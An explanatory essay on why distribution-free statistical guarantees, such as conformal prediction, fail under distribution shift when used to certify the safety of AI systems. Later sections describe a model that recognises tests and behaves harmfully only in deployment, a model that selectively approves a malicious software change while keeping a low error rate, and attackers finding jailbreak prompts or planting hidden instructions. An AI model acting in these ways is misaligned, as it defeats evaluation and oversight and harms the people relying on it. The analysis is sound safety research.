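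Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better when contexts do not repeat. Their bound compares the ranges from any such method with the shortest ranges that a statistician who knows the true distribution could choose for a given average error rate. For ε = 1%, it implies that the method's ranges must be, on average, at least 99% as long as the statistician's ranges at an average error rate of one in 100,000.

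"Every group" includes groups that nobody could describe in advance, such as the 0.1% of patients whose reactions will be the most extreme. The proof that the guarantee must cover these patients uses a very long list of cases drawn from the distribution and treated as the whole population. A sample of n cases from the list almost never contains the same case twice, so it cannot be distinguished from a sample from the original distribution. In the list, however, each context belongs to only one case, so the contexts of the extreme patients define a group. The ranges must therefore be right for 99% of these patients, which makes them so wide that they are wrong for only about one in 100,000 patients overall.

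If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points of blood pressure, a 1% error rate requires a range of about 10 points on either side of the prediction. An error rate of one in 100,000 requires about 18 points, and more if extreme reactions are more common than the bell curve implies. The hospital would also need at least 99,999 calibration patients, because split conformal prediction sets an infinite threshold when there are fewer.

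### Bounding the risk instead of predicting the outcome

A patient's outcome may be too random to predict, but a doctor could make do with a reliable interval for the patient's risk, such as "between 0.5% and 2%". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies such intervals and requires only that they contain the true risk with probability 1 − δ, averaged over patients and samples.

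Even this is too much to ask without assumptions. Suppose every patient has a risk of exactly 1%. If contexts never repeat, their test records look just like those from a population in which 1% of patients are certain to be harmed and the rest have no risk, or one in which 6.25% of patients have a risk of 16% and the rest have none. An interval from 0% to 15% would be wrong for the 6.25% of patients with a 16% risk, which is too many if δ = 5%. Any fixed upper limit below 20% fails in some similar population with an average risk of 1%.

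A method can shorten its intervals on average by varying the limit at random, and Barber calculates how far this can go. If every patient has the same risk t, and t is no greater than δ (itself below one half), the average length of the interval is at least

> t / (2δ)

For t = 1% and δ = 5%, the minimum average length is 10 percentage points, ten times the risk. If t is above δ and at most one half, the minimum is 1 − δ/(2t), so with δ still at 5%, intervals for a risk of 10% must average at least 75 percentage points.

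Neither formula contains n, so testing more patients does not reduce the minimum interval length. Barber also constructs a method whose intervals approach this minimum as data accumulate, provided that the underlying model's risk estimates converge to the truth. At that point the model estimates each patient's risk almost perfectly, but the hospital cannot prove this from the data.

### Assuming that similar contexts carry similar risks

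All these proofs allow the risk to jump from one context to the next. If the risk can change only gradually, the test patients most similar to a new patient are evidence about that patient's risk. Barber gives the standard rates for this case. When a context consists of d measurements and the risk changes at a limited rate, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate from n test patients shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many patients when d = 2, and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. Under the stronger assumption that the risk follows a known formula with d unknown coefficients, the error typically shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes only four times as many patients.

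The hospital cannot use its data to find out how gradually the risk changes and then shorten its intervals to match. Barber cites a 1997 result by Low showing that such adaptation is impossible for an interval at a single given context. Somebody has to assume a limit on how fast the risk changes, and if that assumption is wrong, the guarantee may fail. Such a limit is plausible for a drug's effect at slightly different blood pressures. It is harder to defend for a chatbot, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

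### Contexts that repeat

If there are only a few possible contexts, a conditional guarantee is easy to obtain. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply split conformal prediction separately within each context, so the counting argument applies to each one. With ε = 1%, each context needs at least 99 calibration patients. In the earlier dosing example, each of the ten kinds of patient could get its own 1% guarantee this way, as long as patients of the same kind count as having the same context.

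When the number of contexts is large but finite, the possible guarantee depends on how often a context occurs twice in the data. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) study intervals for the average outcome in a context, which is the risk of harm if the outcome is simply harm or no harm. They again require the intervals to be right only on average over contexts. Suppose there are M equally likely contexts and n data points. When M is much larger than n², almost no context occurs twice, and the intervals cannot shrink towards zero. When M is much smaller than n², they can shrink, at best in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

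Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient give about a billion possible contexts. If all of them are equally likely, a hospital with 1,000 patients has only about 500,000 pairs of patients, and almost no repeated contexts to learn from. A million patients form about 500 billion pairs, of which about 500 will share a context. Most contexts still won't appear in the data, but the repeats are enough to check the model. When two patients share a context, the difference between their outcomes shows how much is due to chance. Lee and Barber use this to estimate how much of the gap between predictions and outcomes is the model's own error. They then put a margin of the same width around every prediction.

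Some combinations of facts are much more common than others, so far fewer contexts can matter in practice than are possible. Lee and Barber therefore count only the contexts needed to cover most of the probability. They also show that knowing exactly how often each context occurs would not improve the lower bound on length, because the relation between context and outcome would still be unknown.

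### Groups named in advance

The remaining option is to choose the groups that matter before looking at the calibration data. If the groups do not overlap, the hospital can set a separate threshold for each one, as it would for a small number of contexts. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error rate is then at most ε within each group.

For a group containing 0.1% of patients, this does not save much data. The hospital needs 99 calibration patients from the group, and finding them takes about 99,000 patients in total, nearly as many as before. The benefit is to patients in the larger named groups, whose ranges can have an error rate of 1%. With a guarantee for all possible groups, the hospital would have to use ranges with an error rate of one in 100,000 for all patients.

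Groups usually overlap, because a patient can be under 25, diabetic and pregnant. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for each named group and giving each patient the highest threshold among their groups. How useful the resulting ranges are depends on how rich the collection of groups is, measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of patients from which the groups can pick out every subset. The VC dimension is d + 1 if each patient has d measurements and the groups are defined as everyone within some distance of some point. The method works well if the VC dimension is far below s × n divided by the square of the logarithm of n. For a slightly stronger guarantee, which covers all exchangeable data, they show that a VC dimension of about 2n or more can make the problem as hard as protecting every group of share s.

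*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an exact guarantee for every group in a finite collection, even when the groups overlap. The method uses quantile regression to fit a threshold that varies with the context. Treating a guarantee for a group as one that holds under a covariate shift towards that group lets the method cover other shifts as well. The hospital chooses a finite list of functions of the context, and the guarantee then holds for every shift that reweights patients by a non-negative combination of those functions.

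*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that in its experiments this method's prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because of the stronger guarantee. It also notes that users must know in advance which kinds of shift to expect.

Jung and colleagues developed another approach to overlapping groups, called multivalid prediction because it aims to be valid for many groups at once. Both approaches define groups by the context alone. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method of Gibbs and colleagues to groups that also depend on the outcome, such as all patients whom the drug would harm. A 1% guarantee for that group means the system recognises possible harm in 99% of the cases where a dose would cause it. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simpler method for groups defined by the outcome alone, which needs about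 1/ε examples of each outcome. With ε = 1%, a hospital with fewer than 99 recorded cases of harm could never rule out harm, so its system would never act.

All these methods guarantee an average over a group, so the errors may be concentrated in part of it. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit this concentration without naming particular groups. They average the error rate over similar contexts to get a smoothed error rate for each context, then control the size of this smoothed function, mainly through its root mean square. Squaring gives high error rates more weight. If the root mean square is at most 1%, the smoothed error rate can exceed 10% in no more than 1% of contexts. An ordinary average of 1% would allow this in up to 10% of contexts. Their guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no assumption about the distribution,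 but it does not cover an individual context whose risk differs sharply from its neighbours'.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

So far, harm has meant a bad outcome after the system acts. A specification may instead count only harm that the action caused, as Dalrymple's sample specification does. This requires knowing how a patient who received the drug would have fared without it. The difference between the two outcomes is the individual treatment effect, and nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

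*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) proves that this rules out even a marginal guarantee. The proof uses two standard assumptions from the study of cause and effect. Among patients with the same recorded context, who gets the drug must be unrelated to how they would react, and every patient must have some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. Under these assumptions alone, if a method's ranges contain the true effect with probability at least 1 − ε on average over patients, their expected length is infinite.

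When contexts do not repeat, the ranges must also include any given effect with probability at least 1 − ε. We cannot tell from data without repeated contexts whether the choice of who got the drug was unrelated to their reactions, so a method that is valid whenever the choice was unrelated must also be valid when it was not. We can then give the missing outcomes any values we like. If a treated patient's blood pressure fell by 10 points, we can suppose that it would have risen by 90 without the drug, and choose every other patient's missing outcome so that the drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 100 points. This leaves the observed data unchanged, so the ranges must allow for this effect, and for any other by the same argument.

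Tao and colleagues also prove that the expected length is infinite when no contexts are recorded, but this result matters less in practice. It relies on samples in which nobody received the drug, so the effect could be anything. If half of all patients receive the drug, a sample of 100 contains no treated patients with probability around 10⁻³⁰. No hospital will ever collect such a sample, but that tiny probability is enough to make the expected length infinite.

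The theorem does not directly apply to a randomised experiment if the method uses the known probability that each patient received the drug. Such a method can construct one valid range for the outcome with the drug and another for the outcome without it, and subtract one from the other. Tao and colleagues note that the resulting ranges are often much wider than necessary. Their proposed method gives shorter ranges but assumes, among other things, that a patient's two possible outcomes are independent given the context. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. The method met its targets in their first simulation, where the two outcomes were independent given the context, but fell short of a 90% target when the outcomes were negatively correlated. In a harder test, the chance of receiving the drug jumped between high and low across a fine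 grid of contexts, and every method they compared fell short, even when the outcomes were independent.

When harm is a yes-or-no outcome, the effect has only three possible values, so infinite ranges are no longer a problem, but we still cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other condition. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 2% of treated patients and 2% of untreated patients come to harm. The drug may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have harmed 2% of patients and saved a different 2%, and the trial cannot distinguish between the two. The harm rate among treated patients is always an upper limit on the rate of harm the drug caused. But Dalrymple's sample specification requires a probability below one in 10,000, and this limit cannot show that the requirement is met in a ward where 2% of patients come to harm whatever the system does.

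## Why no guarantee survives an arbitrary change after testing

A guarantee that holds on average across contexts can still be possible when guarantees for single contexts are not, but only if the test and deployment data come from the same distribution. If they do not, the average guarantee also fails, and a larger test sample does not help.

Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's drug changes an ingredient after testing. In the safe world, the new tablets work exactly like the old ones. In the harmful world, they injure everyone who takes them. The test records are the same in both worlds, so the system gives out the drug equally often in both. If it gives the drug to half of all patients, it injures that half in the harmful world, however good its test record was.

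The argument has four premises:

- The system's decision depends only on the evidence it has when it acts, and perhaps on random numbers of its own.
- That evidence has the same distribution in both worlds.
- The action is harmless in the safe world and always causes harm in the harmful one.
- The guarantee must hold in both worlds.

The first two premises imply that the system acts with the same probability, a, in both worlds. In the harmful world a is then also the harm rate, so the guarantee requires a ≤ ε. With ε = 1%, the system can treat at most 1% of patients, even if the new tablets are perfectly safe. If the harmful tablets injure only a share h of the people who take them, the limit is

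> a ≤ ε / h

With h = 20%, for example, the system can treat 5% of patients.

This limit does not depend on the number of test patients, n. The proofs in the previous section used regions of contexts so small that a sample of a given size would probably miss them. Here, the hospital could have tested every patient who ever took the old tablets and still know nothing about the new ones.

To get a useful guarantee, the hospital has to drop one of the premises. It can test every new batch, so that the evidence differs between the two worlds, or it can assume that a change of ingredient never does much harm, which rules out the harmful world. Monitoring the first patients who take the new tablets also provides evidence, but too late to protect those patients.

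### Knowing the new inputs but not the outcomes

A hospital often knows something about its new patients before treating them. If it opens a second clinic, it may have their measurements but no record of how they react to the drug. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation: learning from examples with known outcomes in one population, and predicting outcomes in another population where only the inputs are known. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it solvable:

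- **Similar inputs.** Wherever two candidate prediction rules disagree, the region of disagreement contains nearly the same share of patients in both clinics.
- **A shared rule.** At least one candidate rule has a low error rate in both clinics.
- **Covariate shift.** Patients with the same measurements react the same way in both clinics.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together. A bound from 2006, which Ben-David and colleagues cite, holds for every candidate rule:

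> error in deployment ≤ error in testing + d + λ

Here d measures how much the inputs differ between the two clinics, and λ is the lowest sum of error rates in the two clinics that any candidate rule achieves. If a rule is wrong for 1% of patients in testing, d is 2%, and λ is 1%, then the rule is wrong for at most 4% of patients in deployment.

Covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions is not enough for a guarantee. For any learning method and any number of examples, Ben-David and colleagues construct a case in which, with probability at least one half, the method's error rate is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

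For covariate shift with similar inputs, their construction interleaves two sets of points. Suppose the system predicts harm from a single reading on a scale from 1 to 2,000. Patients at the old clinic have only odd readings, and patients at the new clinic have only even ones, all equally common. The share of patients within any range of readings differs between the clinics by at most 0.1 percentage points. Every patient at the old clinic tolerated the drug. At the new clinic, either everyone will tolerate it or nobody will. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no reading occurs at both clinics. Any prediction about a new patient is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a method's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

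Under covariate shift with a shared rule, the guarantee fails for a different reason. Suppose the new clinic sees only patients with readings in the top 1% of the scale. At the old clinic, a rule that predicts harm for this group is wrong for only 1% of patients, and a rule that never predicts harm is wrong for none. One of these rules will be right for everyone at the new clinic, so a shared rule exists either way, but the old clinic's records are not enough to tell which one it is.

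The hospital can estimate d from measurements alone, but it needs outcomes from the new clinic to estimate λ, because λ includes an error rate there. So before it starts treating patients, the hospital cannot check one of the two assumptions that together guarantee success.

Assuming covariate shift helps when the same input occurs in both populations, but that is rare when there are many possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under much stronger assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings they describe, most of these examples can come from the new population and don't need outcomes, so they are easier to collect.

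Engineers often try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to test cases that resemble the new population. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples with identical data from the old population. Reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to almost zero in the first example, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second, because the cases that get the most weight have different outcomes in the new population.

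A more recent approach trains a neural network to compute features that look alike in both populations. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which the network finds such features and makes few errors on the old population but still fails on the new one.

### One prediction after an unannounced change

In domain adaptation, the change in population is known, but a system that makes predictions continuously may get no warning of one. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) considers a procedure that issues a prediction range at each step, then receives the actual outcome and updates itself. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every range has at most an ε chance of missing the outcome, given everything known when the procedure issues it.

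Fang's Proposition 3.1 shows that no procedure that issues bounded ranges can keep its guarantee if the distribution can change in any way at any time. For any step and any small number η, some changed process has exactly the same history up to that step, including the new input, but makes the next range almost certain to miss. With probability at least 1 − η, that range's chance of missing is at least 1 − η.

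The proof works because the procedure must issue its range before the outcome is known. Suppose the ranges for a patient's blood pressure change almost always lie between −100 and +100 points. After the process changes, the next patient's blood pressure change follows a bell curve with a mean of 104 and a standard deviation of 1. It falls within 100 points only about three times in 100,000, so the range almost certainly misses it. A larger shift would defeat wider ranges in the same way, so only a range that includes every possible number is safe.

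A rise of 104 points is medically unrealistic, but excluding it because blood pressure has physical limits requires an assumption about deployment. Such limits also do not help when the only possible outcomes are harm and no harm, because any prediction that rules out harm is wrong if harm has become certain.

Much smaller changes can also push the miss rate far above its target. In one of Fang's simulations, the average outcome moved by two standard deviations of the noise after 4,000 steps, and after 7,000 steps one input's effect reversed and the noise tripled. Ordinary split conformal prediction, set to a 5% miss rate and continually recalibrated on recent data, averaged a 28% miss rate over the worst 500 steps of a typical run. A single failure has little effect on a long-run average, and Fang shows that such averages can be controlled without assumptions about the shift.

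### Are real changes mild?

Most changes are gradual, and a system that worked last year usually works this year. This is a reasonable argument for deploying a system without worrying about scenarios invented to defeat a proof, but a guarantee that relies on it is no longer free of assumptions. Someone has to say how large a change the guarantee covers and why a larger one will not happen.

A case study of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how difficult that can be. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models on supply-chain records from before February 2020. The models covered eight tasks, each predicting one field of a transaction, such as its payment terms. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and the other half to check them. The final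 test used records from after July 2020. Lee repeated the procedure with 50 models per task that differed only in their random seeds.

For comparison, Lee also ran a version using only data from before the pandemic, with training on data from 2018, calibration on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half. The table gives the average share of sets that contained the right answer.

| Field to predict | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 | Drop (points) | Drop in 2019 (points) |
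|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms (order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

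The 2019 column supports the objection, since no task lost more than two percentage points in that ordinary year. But a company that relied on that record would have expected similarly small losses in 2020. Instead, three of the eight tasks lost more than 70 points, even though the calibration data included the first months of the pandemic.

The models that predicted the shipping condition and the sales group relied mainly on the document number, which is new for almost every transaction. A careful engineer might have left that number out, so better-designed models may be in less danger than these collapses suggest. However, performance on each task had dropped by at most two points in the 2019 comparison, so that test gave little sign of the weakness.

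Lee then checked whether standard shift detectors, which compare old and new inputs without needing the outcomes, could have given a useful warning. All three detectors reported a shift in all eight tasks, including predicting the sales office, which lost almost nothing. The strength of their signals barely correlated with the damage (at most 0.19). An operator who stopped every system that triggered an alarm would have stopped the reliable ones along with the failing ones.

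The models' confidence was also misleading, because it rose after July 2020 on the three tasks that collapsed. Test scores did not help to choose among the 50 versions of each model either, because versions that scored above average before July did not tend to do so afterwards. For the shipping point, the median version still reached 89.9%, but enough versions failed that the average fell to 72.7%.

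Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign. Across these eight tasks and eight others from different fields, the correlation between this reliance and the drop was 0.85. The measure worked best for the type of model in the main study, which builds decision trees one after another, and was much weaker for neural networks. It also missed one of the other datasets, in which the drop ranged from nothing to 74 points depending on the random seed. The measure can help a developer decide which models to examine, but it does not limit the error rate after a shift.

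### New uses and deliberate attacks

A pandemic changes the world around a system, but releasing an AI system can also cause changes, including in who uses it and for what. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of the institute's research agenda, explains why new uses are a problem for trained models. The training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions match those data but differ elsewhere. Which one the model learns depends on details such as its architecture and the training algorithm. The two worlds of the argument can therefore have the same surroundings and differ only in the model, with both models having passed the same tests.

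Even an uncommon new use can break a tight bound. Suppose testers have shown that a chatbot causes harm in at most 0.1% of requests. If 2% of later requests come from a use that the tests did not include, the overall harm rate could be as high as 2.1%.

Attackers change the distribution on purpose, and they can study the finished system first. Suppose one in a million prompts of a certain kind makes the chatbot give dangerous instructions. A test of a million such prompts could easily include no harmful ones, but an attacker who tries several million will probably find one and can then reuse or publish it. A failure that had a one-in-a-million chance in testing may then occur almost every time someone uses that prompt.

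The attacker may be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, one of the threats UK AISI wants theorists to model, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them while working for the user.

### Systems that change what they predict

A system can also shift its own data without any attacker. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. If a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default, the high rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains the name by analogy with performative utterances, sentences that perform an action, such as a promise.

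The following loan example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues. In past records, 60% of a group of applicants repaid. The bank predicts 60% and offers the group better terms than average, so 63% repay. It retrains its model and predicts 63%, the terms improve again, and 63.9% repay. After more rounds, the prediction and the actual rate settle at about 64.3%. The model is then performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The original test was accurate for past applicants, but using the model changed the repayment rate and made its prediction wrong.

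Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the measure of error has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when conformal prediction can give a guarantee at the stable point. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number, L. If L = 0.5, changing the model by a distance of 0.1 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite sample can guarantee the desired error rate in all such environments and still rule out any outcomes.

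Their proof also uses two worlds. Suppose a model outputs a probability that a borrower will default. In the first world, the true default rate is always one in a million above that figure, unless the figure is already close to 100%. In the second, it is always one in a million below, unless the figure is close to zero. The two default rates differ by at most two in a million for any given figure, so a thousand borrowers will produce the same record in both worlds with a probability of at least 99.8%. But at the stable point, where the model's figure matches the true rate, almost everyone defaults in the first world and almost nobody does in the second. A prediction that rules out either outcome is therefore wrong in one of the two worlds.

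For L below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs more data, by a factor of about

> 1 / (1 − L)²

The amount of data needed is multiplied by 4 when L = 0.5 and by 100 when L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate L for a bank that lends to everyone with a credit score above a cutoff. L is the effect of getting a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of default by 10 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.1 and the bank needs about a quarter more data. If the density of applicants near some score is eight times as high, L is 0.8 and the bank needs 25 times as much data.

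The bank has to know a limit on L for every rule it might adopt, but it can observe the effects only of rules it has tried. The guarantee also applies only at or near the stable point, so it may not protect borrowers in earlier rounds of retraining.

### Models that recognise tests

A capable model might distinguish testing from deployment and behave differently in each. As a worst case, UK AISI describes a model that behaves just like a well-aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. If such a model can recognise every test, its test record is identical to a safe model's, and the two-worlds argument applies to telling them apart.

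Imperfect recognition still weakens the evidence. Suppose a model causes harm at some fixed rate whenever it classifies a situation as real use, and never when it classifies the situation as a test. Let r be the probability that it recognises a test, and f the probability that it mistakes real use for a test. Then

> harm rate in deployment = harm rate in testing × (1 − f) / (1 − r)

With r = 99% and f = 50%, the harm rate in deployment is 50 times the rate in testing. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without harm give an upper bound of 0.1% on the harm rate in testing, but the rate in deployment could be as high as 5%.

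Testers have no direct way to measure r. They can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model can detect a test without making any such remark. They can also make tests harder to detect, for example by using copies of real requests, but a model that takes actions may detect that they have no real consequences.

UK AISI lists a related open problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which is to determine whether a model contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave badly. A solution might produce training data that resembles deployment data closely enough to reduce the shift between them.

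### Failures that a model could place

Even if the distribution never changes and the model behaves the same in tests as in use, a small error rate can still leave a large risk. UK AISI hopes to prove that certain training methods, given enough resources, produce systems that are honest in all but a share ε of cases. Its alignment team writes in its agenda that such proofs leave a gap, because standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed according to the underlying data, while a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control where they occur.

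Suppose an AI system reviews 10,000 changes to a company's software, with a guarantee that it wrongly approves at most 0.1% of them. One of the changes would give an outsider control of the company's servers. If the system's failures are random, it has at most a 0.1% chance of approving that change. But a system that fails selectively can approve it every time and judge the other 9,999 correctly. Its error rate is then 0.01%, which still satisfies the guarantee.

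The guarantee is true in both cases, so a more accurate estimate of the error rate would not reveal the difference. To limit the damage, the company would need a bound that weights errors by their harm, or a separate bound for the critical changes. Either bound would require someone to identify in advance which errors would do the most harm.

UK AISI suggests research on making a model choose at random among acceptable solutions, so that it cannot pick the one that best serves a hidden aim. It also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response is decisive. Averaging works well against random failures, because most outputs will be correct. It protects much less against a model that chooses when to fail, since the model could give the same wrong answer every time the critical case comes up.

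## Guarantees that assume nothing about the data

If the world can change without warning, no useful system can keep its chance of harm low on every occasion. Some probabilistic guarantees still hold for any data, but they guarantee something different. Some of them limit average harm over a long series of cases, which the system keeps low by correcting itself as outcomes come in. Others rely on random numbers that the designer generates, whose distribution is known because the designer chose it.

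### Correcting the range after every miss

The best-known method for long-run averages is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for data that arrive one case at a time. As in split conformal prediction, a threshold based on earlier errors turns each prediction into a range. The new element is that the miss rate used to pick the threshold, called the level here, changes over time. It starts at the target ε. After each patient, the hospital checks whether the reaction fell inside the range and updates the level:

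> new level = old level + γ × (ε − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the reaction fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With ε = 1%, a miss then lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points, which widens the next range. A success raises the level by 0.005 percentage points, which narrows the next range slightly. It therefore takes 99 successes to undo one miss.

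Three misses at the very start would take the level from 1% to just below zero. At a level of zero or less, the range includes every possible reaction, so it cannot miss, and the level can only rise. The level can therefore become negative only through a miss that starts from a positive level. Since one miss lowers it by less than γ, it always stays above −γ. After T patients and M misses, the updates add up to a level of ε + γ(εT − M), which gives

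> ε + γ(εT − M) > −γ, so M < εT + (ε + γ)/γ

For 10,000 patients, the right side is 100 + 3 = 103, so there can be at most 102 misses, and the realised miss rate is below 1.03%. This one-sided bound comes from Fang. Gibbs and Candès state a looser, two-sided version, which would allow a miss rate of 2.99%.

The argument contains no probabilities, so the bound holds for every sequence of patients, even one chosen by someone who knows the method and wants it to fail. It also holds for any model, although a poor model will need wide ranges. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual ones, because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

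Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how volatile each of 12 stocks would be the next day, with a target miss rate of 10%. A version with a fixed level strayed far from the target for long periods on four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate stayed as close to 10% as it would if misses were independent random events, each with a 10% chance.

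A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the ranges less stable. With γ = 0.05, the excess over 100 misses falls from 3 to 1.2. With γ = 1, a single miss at the start would make the range infinite for the next 99 patients. The rule would then keep the average down by following each miss with a run of ranges that include every possible value. This is valid but has little to do with prediction.

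The hospital also can't observe a patient's reaction unless the dosing system gives the drug. If a range includes unsafe values, the system withholds the drug, and nobody learns whether the range would have missed the reaction. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting harms instead of misses. The proof requires only that no error can occur when the level is zero or below, and the system harms nobody at those levels because it treats nobody. The same bound therefore limits the number of patients harmed.

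Someone still has to record each harm promptly. If harms are discovered only after another 500 patients, all 500 could be injured before the first correction. An unrecorded harm is worse, because the rule counts it as a success and narrows the next range.

### From the record of misses to the true risk

A record of misses depends partly on luck, so Fang studies the true miss rate of each range, which is its chance of missing given everything the hospital knew when it issued the range. Nobody can observe this rate, but Fang proves that a modified version of the method bounds its running average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average stays at or below ε from the start, however the data change.

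The proof compares the chance of a miss at each step with the outcome, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The outcome equals the chance on average, whatever the distribution is at that step, so the differences between them are unlikely to add up to a large total. Known inequalities give a limit that this total never exceeds, except with probability δ. Adding the limit to the number of misses gives a certified count, which is at least the sum of the true chances with the same exception.

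Fang then applies the updating rule to the certified count and starts the level lower to leave room for one more miss. The system issues a finite range only when the certified count would stay within the allowance of εt even if the next range missed.

This delays the first finite range. With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and the version that gave the narrowest ranges in Fang's simulations, the system issues only infinite ranges for about the first 1,550 patients. Part of this delay is unavoidable. Before the hundredth patient, a single miss would push the average above 1%, and a sudden change could make any finite range certain to miss. Any method with Fang's guarantee must therefore issue an infinite range for each of these patients with probability at least 95%.

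The simulation with two abrupt changes from the previous section had a target of 5%. Under Fang's method, the running average stayed below the target in all 500 runs and peaked at 3.9% in a typical run, compared with 5.9% under ordinary adaptive conformal inference. Fang's method gave infinite ranges for 16% of the first 4,000 steps and 3% of the later ones, and its finite ranges were 2% to 7% wider.

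A running average gives distant and recent results equal weight. Fang also proves a version of the guarantee for recent periods, but it makes the ranges much less useful. When the guarantee always had to cover the latest 500 steps, the method issued infinite ranges 96% of the time. The method estimates the misses in a window by subtracting one running total from another. The uncertainty in those totals grows with the length of the record, but the allowance for 500 steps stays at 25 misses. When the window covered the latest half of the record, the share of infinite ranges started at 46% and later fell below 10%.

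Ordinary adaptive conformal inference did fairly well over short periods, even without such a guarantee. Over the worst 500 steps of a typical run, its true miss rate averaged 7.5%, compared with 28% for split conformal prediction. A forecaster who can tolerate some misses may find it more useful than a method that has the guarantee but usually produces no forecast.

### What a low average allows

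The bound limits the number of misses to 102, but not when they happen. Suppose the first 9,898 patients react exactly as predicted. The level rises to about 50%, and if reactions then become steadily more extreme, the rule can miss 102 times in a row. In a hospital that treats about 100 patients a week, all 102 misses could occur in a single week.

The hospital can prevent such a cluster by capping the level at 1%. At most three harms can then occur in a row, and the bound on the total still holds because a cap can only lower the level. But the system can no longer use a quiet period to justify narrower ranges, so it treats fewer patients.

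Because the miss rate is an average, the misses may also be concentrated in one kind of patient. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that controls the miss rate within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap and an adversary chooses the data.

A rule can meet the target trivially by issuing the full range for 99% of patients and an empty range for the other 1%. It misses 1% of the time but gives the hospital no information about any patient. Bastani and colleagues' method also rules this out by requiring the correct miss rate separately for each threshold it uses. Always issuing the full range would fail this requirement because it never misses.

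For each combination of group and threshold, the gap between the realised miss rate and the target shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases with that combination. With 100 cases, the gap is on the order of ten percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use for a 1% target in small groups.

The hospital also has to learn the outcome after every case. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) develops a version for systems that receive no outcomes once in use. That version sets its thresholds from a fixed sample, so its guarantee again depends on later cases resembling the sample.

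A long-run average is the wrong goal when a single miss can cause irreversible harm. If an AI system controlling a power grid causes a collapse that kills thousands of people, the rule counts one miss and becomes more cautious, but later successes cannot reverse the deaths. A smaller ε does not solve this. With a target of one in a million, Fang's result means the system must almost always refuse to act for the first million cases, and after that the target still allows one catastrophe.

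### Noise that protects any dataset

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much the published result of an analysis can reveal about any one person in the data. The guarantee comes from noise that the designer adds. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of patients its drug has harmed. It adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of noise of size z is proportional to e^(−k|z|). Changing one patient's record changes the true count by at most 1, so it can change the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^k:

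> P(result, given the real record) ≤ e^k × P(result, given any other record)

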